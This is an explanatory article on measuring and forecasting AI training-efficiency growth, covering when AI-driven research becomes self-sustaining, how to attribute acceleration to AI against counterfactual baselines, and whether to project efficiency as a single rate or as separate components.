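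AI might also improve only some parts of the training process. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, split equally between two necessary steps. If AI cuts the compute needed for one step by a factor of ten, the total falls to 55 units, a 1.8-fold efficiency gain. Even if that step needed no compute, the gain would be only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the step that AI cannot improve accounts for most of the compute.

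### A threshold that depends on the residual twice

Cunningham and colleagues turn their argument into a rough calculation. Progress in AI becomes self-sustaining if

r × s × m > 1

Here, s is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and m is the number of points gained per unit of log efficiency. They set r at 1 and m at 6.5, so s has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

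The economists estimate that each point actually raises engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still doubtful. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the benefit per point is rising.

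Replacing the threefold efficiency rate with Ho's tenfold one means changing m as well as r, because both depend on how we divide past progress. Changing only r, to 2.1, lowers the threshold to 7 per cent, below the estimated 9, and so seems to reverse the result, but it creates a contradiction. If m is still 6.5, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points to the index, about as much as it has risen each year. A tenfold efficiency gain each year would therefore explain the entire rise, and growth in compute would explain none of it.

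If compute grew 5 times a year and efficiency 10 times, effective compute grew 50-fold. A rise of 15 points then gives an m of only 3.8 and a threshold of about 12 per cent. Crediting half of the log efficiency gain to larger training runs halves r and raises the threshold to about 25 per cent. The estimate of 9 per cent is below the threshold in both cases, but a small error in the inputs could change the first result.

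In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as very loose and as a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems fair. The calculation is more useful for checking whether a set of assumptions is consistent than for deciding whether an acceleration has begun.

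### Has AI already accelerated research?

Laboratories also want to know how much AI has sped up their own progress. Anthropic, for example, has a test for a twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Such a test requires comparing this year's pace with what it would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. An earlier year's pace is not an adequate substitute, because compute, staff and data may also have changed since then.

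Suppose effective compute used to grow 15-fold a year, from 5 times more compute and 3 times more efficiency. It then grows 225-fold in one year, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Compute grew 10-fold that year, so the remaining efficiency gain is 22.5-fold. How much of the acceleration came from AI depends on what would have happened otherwise:

| Assumed year without AI's help | Growth of effective compute | Acceleration due to AI |
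|---|---|---|
| Same as earlier years | 15× | 2.0 |
| 10× compute, efficiency follows the calendar | 30× | 1.6 |
| 10× compute, efficiency follows compute | 48× | 1.4 |
| 10× compute, efficiency follows the calendar, new human-made data adds a factor of 3 | 90× | 1.2 |

The acceleration is twofold only if we assume that nothing else changed. A company that wanted to avoid passing the threshold could assume that more progress would have happened that year without AI, so companies should publish this assumption in advance.

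Direct measures of AI's work do not show how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from chatbots that produced short snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But code is an input to research, and eight times as much of it could speed up research by much less than eight times if engineers were already waiting for experiments to finish.

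Counting AI's discoveries can also exaggerate its effect on the trend. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, starting with the low-hanging ones. If an agent finds an improvement that an engineer would have found a month later, AI has only brought it forward by a month.

An experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, is consistent with this. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of additional speed. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The experiment covers one narrow task, and the agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is more a reason for caution about extrapolating early gains than a measurement of AI's limits.

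### The case for a single term

Given these difficulties, a forecaster might reasonably project the residual as a single rate, which is simple and includes causes nobody has thought of. Adding up only the named causes amounts to setting the contribution of all others to zero. Someone who had listed every known source of efficiency in 2018 would probably have left out reasoning training.

Named parts can also overlap. Patel and Han's separate gains for data and model recipes multiply to 44, but changing both together gave a gain of only about 15. A forecaster who projected each part separately and multiplied the results would repeat this overcounting every year. The total is also often easier to estimate than the parts. In Ho and colleagues' study of language models, small changes to the fit shifted how much progress was attributed to data and how much to parameters, but the combined rate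 was much more stable.

These are good reasons to use a single term when the inputs are likely to keep growing in their old proportions. Breaking the residual into parts adds little to a forecast for next year if compute growth doesn't change. But in a forecast over a decade, or under a cap on compute, a single rate hides the most important assumption, which is that the inputs will keep growing in those proportions.

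As a compromise, a forecaster can keep an aggregate but separate the parts that would respond differently to the scenario. In the example, these are gains that continue with time, gains that depend on compute, and gains that have a ceiling. The forecaster can keep the unexplained remainder as its own term, with a stated rule for how it grows, so that the forecast still accounts for unknown causes.

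A rate should be reported with a baseline that specifies the old method, the level of compute, the measure of performance and whether the compute count includes teacher models and RL. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the rate already includes the growth of training runs.

The forecast interval should cover uncertainty about both the rate of past efficiency growth and its composition. If efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 10 a year, effective compute in the example rises between 53-fold and 160,000-fold over the four years. The upper end is probably too high, because it combines a fast past rate with the assumption that none of that growth depended on compute. A forecaster can give such combinations less weight, but should say so.

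The forecast can then be tested against later models. In the first year of the slowdown, efficiency should rise 3.0-fold if it follows the calendar, 2.2-fold if half of it follows compute, 1.7-fold if half came from data curation that is now exhausted, and 1.6-fold if all of it follows compute. Current measurements are too imprecise to tell these apart after one year. After four years, the gain should be 81-fold if efficiency follows the calendar, which should stand out, but the gains would still be similar if half came from exhausted data curation (9-fold) or if all of it follows compute (6.6-fold).

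Researchers could separate those two by training an old recipe on new datasets, to see whether data is still improving, and by training old and new recipes at several levels of compute, to see whether the gains grow with scale. Cunningham and colleagues also ask laboratories to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems.

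A laboratory could learn what drives new discoveries by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more compute. That would be expensive, so the economists suggest using AI labour in place of extra staff. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but informed by experience of teams running short of researchers or compute.
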